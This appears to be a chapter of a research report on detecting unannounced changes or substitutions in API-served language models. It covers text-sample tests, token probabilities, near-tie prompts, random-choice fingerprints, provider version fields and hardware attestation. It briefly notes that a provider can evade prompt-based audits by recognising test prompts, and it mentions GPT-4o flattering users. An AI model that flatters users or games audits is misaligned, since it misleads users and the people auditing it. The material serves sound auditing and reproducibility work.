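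Scores can also stay almost the same when the model has changed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared models with quantized copies, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits to save memory. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one large Llama model scored 78.17% and its quantized copy 77.84%. By the formula above, detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 250,000 questions per version, and MMLU has about 14,000.

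People who use a model through a chat window are less able to detect a change than API customers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a trial of 25 prompts on seven Claude models through Anthropic's website. The site gave no fixed version identifier and no control over the settings, so the testers had to rely on the displayed model name and the time of each answer.

### Comparing whole samples of text

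A customer who only wants to know whether something changed doesn't need to mark answers right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself:

1. They took 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of two models. Each answer was at most 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
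2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which the two texts matched.
3. They checked whether answers from the same model matched each other more than they matched the other model's answers.
4. To judge whether the gap could be chance, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often a random split gives a gap as large.

With 250 answers per model and a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies the researchers had quantized or watermarked. Its power was much lower against copies that used 16-bit numbers, a mild and common form of rounding.

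The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. At the 1% significance level they used, they would expect to flag fewer than one by chance. Some services differed from Meta's weights as much as a completely different model would have.

Meta had published the Llama weights, so the researchers could run the genuine model themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that with GPT-4o or Claude. A customer of those companies has to compare new answers with ones saved from the same API before the change.

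Cai and colleagues were less optimistic about the method. They tested whether an auditor could catch a provider that secretly sold a cheaper model under an expensive one's name. For smaller models, the text comparison detected quantized copies less than 20% of the time. It worked better for larger ones, but if the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the quantized copy, the test did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family but not its size, and a one-line system prompt could make it identify itself as a different model.

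*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs fewer queries and makes them harder for a provider to recognise. But it also requires the auditor to run a genuine copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models.

### Token probabilities and near-ties

Before a model produces each token, it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities, usually as logarithms. They contain far more information than the answer alone. If a model outputs "yes", the reader can't tell whether "yes" had a probability of 51% or 99%, and a small change in the weights might change that probability without changing the word.

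Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used this in a very cheap test. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the token probabilities. They repeated this several times on each of two dates, averaged each token's probability for each date, and measured how much the averages had changed. They tried this method and two alternatives on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small models. In the table, accuracy is the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

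| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text comparison, as in Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The new method, which uses token probabilities, clearly costs less than asking algebra questions, but its advantage in accuracy is uncertain because the two methods' margins of error overlap. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning, a much smaller change than any developer would think worth releasing.

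The researchers then checked 189 services every hour for more than four months. Because they made so many comparisons, they raised an alarm only when the measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. When they wrote to four of the providers about earlier alarms, two didn't answer and the other two said they couldn't share details.

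The main drawback is that many providers don't return the probabilities. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the providers that didn't. Providers can also make the test more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter.

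Some of the same researchers have since achieved similar sensitivity from text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that make two first tokens almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the more likely token, but when two are tied, tiny variations in the computation determine which one it outputs each time. Even a slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same token every time.

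To find prompts with two equally likely single-token answers, they send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five of these prompts, and later check for a change by sending each one three more times. If the two answers are still equally likely, all three responses to a prompt will be identical a quarter of the time by chance, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand (¼⁵).

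On a benchmark of altered models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In a live trial on 53 services over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model. The researchers chose mostly cheap services, so the trial is weak evidence of how often the leading developers' most expensive models change. A customer may also have to find new prompts after each change, because the ties that the old prompts relied on are gone.

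### A test on current models

The most recent of these methods is also among the easiest to use. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. They collected 1,000 answers to each of five such prompts from the genuine model, then 50 answers to each from the service under test. They compared how often each option came up in the two sets and combined the five results into one decision about whether the service was running the genuine model.

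This test was tried in October 2026 on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with each model standing in for each of the others. For the four models studied most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored reference cost less than $1. The test could also tell apart models from the same family, such as two versions of Claude or DeepSeek.

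That success rate is weak evidence about false alarms, since only one in 16 of the cases involved a service running the model it claimed to. The test also looked only for one named model substituted for another. It didn't cover smaller changes, such as a developer lightly retraining a model and keeping its name.

The test often raised false alarms when the model was the same but its settings differed. Harmless-looking changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on answer length, triggered false alarms in up to 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5, and more often for some other models. The test flagged GPT-6 Sol every time after larger changes, such as giving the model a persona.

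### Version information from the provider

Customers would not need to detect changes themselves if the provider reported each one in the response. OpenAI has offered a `system_fingerprint` field, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values between March and May 2026, always sending the same prompt with the same settings from the same account.

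No model name returned a single, stable fingerprint. The steadiest, the May 2024 GPT-4o snapshot, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the April 2025 GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a dated name doesn't identify one fixed system. This is true of the whole system, including hardware and serving software, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI changed the weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot from June to December 2025 and saw no shift in its token probabilities. The most likely explanation for the varying fingerprints is that OpenAI runs the same weights on many slightly different servers.

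The field's one practical use was letting outsiders tell which snapshot the alias gpt-4o pointed to. The alias shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

### Changes that look like a new model

An alarm means that the answers have changed, which can happen for several reasons other than retraining.

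A model's answers vary even at a temperature of zero, because the servers process many customers' requests together and the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly. Comparing the old version with itself, as in the 2023 study, shows how much variation to expect without a model change.

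API customers usually write their own system prompt, but a reseller or an app may add another without telling them, so a customer who suspects a model change should, if possible, repeat the test directly on the developer's API.

Quantization lowers the precision of a model's weights without any new training. The model keeps most of its abilities, but individual answers can differ, so a customer may still want to know about the change.

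A test may detect a change because the customer's requests went to a different model or server, or to a new version on trial. Repeating the test from a second account or at another time of day can reveal this. If the change appears on only one route, the provider probably hasn't replaced the model for everyone.

In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults in its systems that had made Claude's answers worse. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and nobody identified them for weeks. A customer could easily have mistaken them for a change of model. A fault that affects only some requests is also hard to measure. If the refusal rate had fallen by 20 points on the affected requests, the overall rate would have fallen by only about 3 points.

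How long a change lasts helps to separate these causes, because a fault or busy period usually passes while a new version tends to stay. In their live trial, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues counted a change only if the answers had been steady for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days afterwards. This rule delays detection but prevents many false alarms.

### Limits of an alarm

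None of these methods can show why a model changed. A shift in the probabilities after the letter "x" looks much the same whether the developer has retrained the model, bought new chips or edited a hidden prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore suggest using their test as a cheap first check that triggers a closer investigation. The customer can then run its own safety prompts and ask the provider what changed, though the provider may not answer.

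An alarm also doesn't show whether the model has become better at helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers often test those abilities on versions without safety training, which outsiders can't get. An alarm wouldn't prove that a developer had broken California's law either, since a detectable change may be far too small to count as a substantial modification.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence. Adding a new tool can make an unchanged model riskier without changing its answers to simple prompts. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a provider that has prepared for prompt-based tests can evade any of them.

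A provider can instead use hardware to prove which model it is running. The model runs in a sealed part of the chip that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and software. When Cai and colleagues tried this on a small Llama model, it reduced tokens per second by less than 3% under heavy use. Ristea and Mavroudis expect the method to take much more work at commercial scale. It also requires the provider's agreement, and the providers that customers have most reason to doubt are the least likely to agree.

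### Research on models that may change or disappear

Scientists who study hosted models have the same problem as customers, but their results have to remain useful for years. If a second team repeats an experiment and gets a different result, the first team may have made a mistake, the second may have used a different method, or the model may have changed. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, a model's name alone doesn't let anyone tell these apart. Researchers can make it much easier by publishing the following with their results:

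- the exact model name in the request, and the name in the response, which would have exposed the Gemini redirects
- the date and time of each request, and which company's API received it
- every setting, including temperature, answer length, reasoning effort and random seed
- the full prompts, with any system prompt and tools
- every answer as the model gave it, including refusals, errors and repeated runs
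- any version data or token probabilities that the API returned.

The stored answers are the most valuable record, because others can reanalyse them after the model has gone. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and responses, so Narayanan and Kapoor could read GPT-4's supposed reasoning about prime numbers and notice that it had skipped the divisions needed to test them. With only accuracy scores, the argument about what those scores meant would have been much harder to settle.

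It would also be worth saving a reference sample on the day of the experiment, such as 1,000 answers to each of the five prompts that Miao and colleagues used. At their prices, this costs less than a dollar for most models. Anyone who later wants to repeat the experiment could first run the cheap test to check whether the API still gives the same pattern of answers.

After a developer withdraws a version, published results still show how it behaved, but nobody can check them with new prompts. The results may not apply to its successor, even if the successor has the same product name. A paper on how often GPT-4o flattered its users in ChatGPT, for instance, should give the dates of its tests in the title or abstract.

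Researchers who hear that a model version is about to be withdrawn should first run at least part of their experiment on both the old and new versions. Running the same few hundred prompts on both lets later readers judge how far the old findings apply to the new version. Where the research question allows, researchers can also include a model with public weights and keep a copy of the weights, so that part of the study stays repeatable even if companies change or withdraw the models they host.
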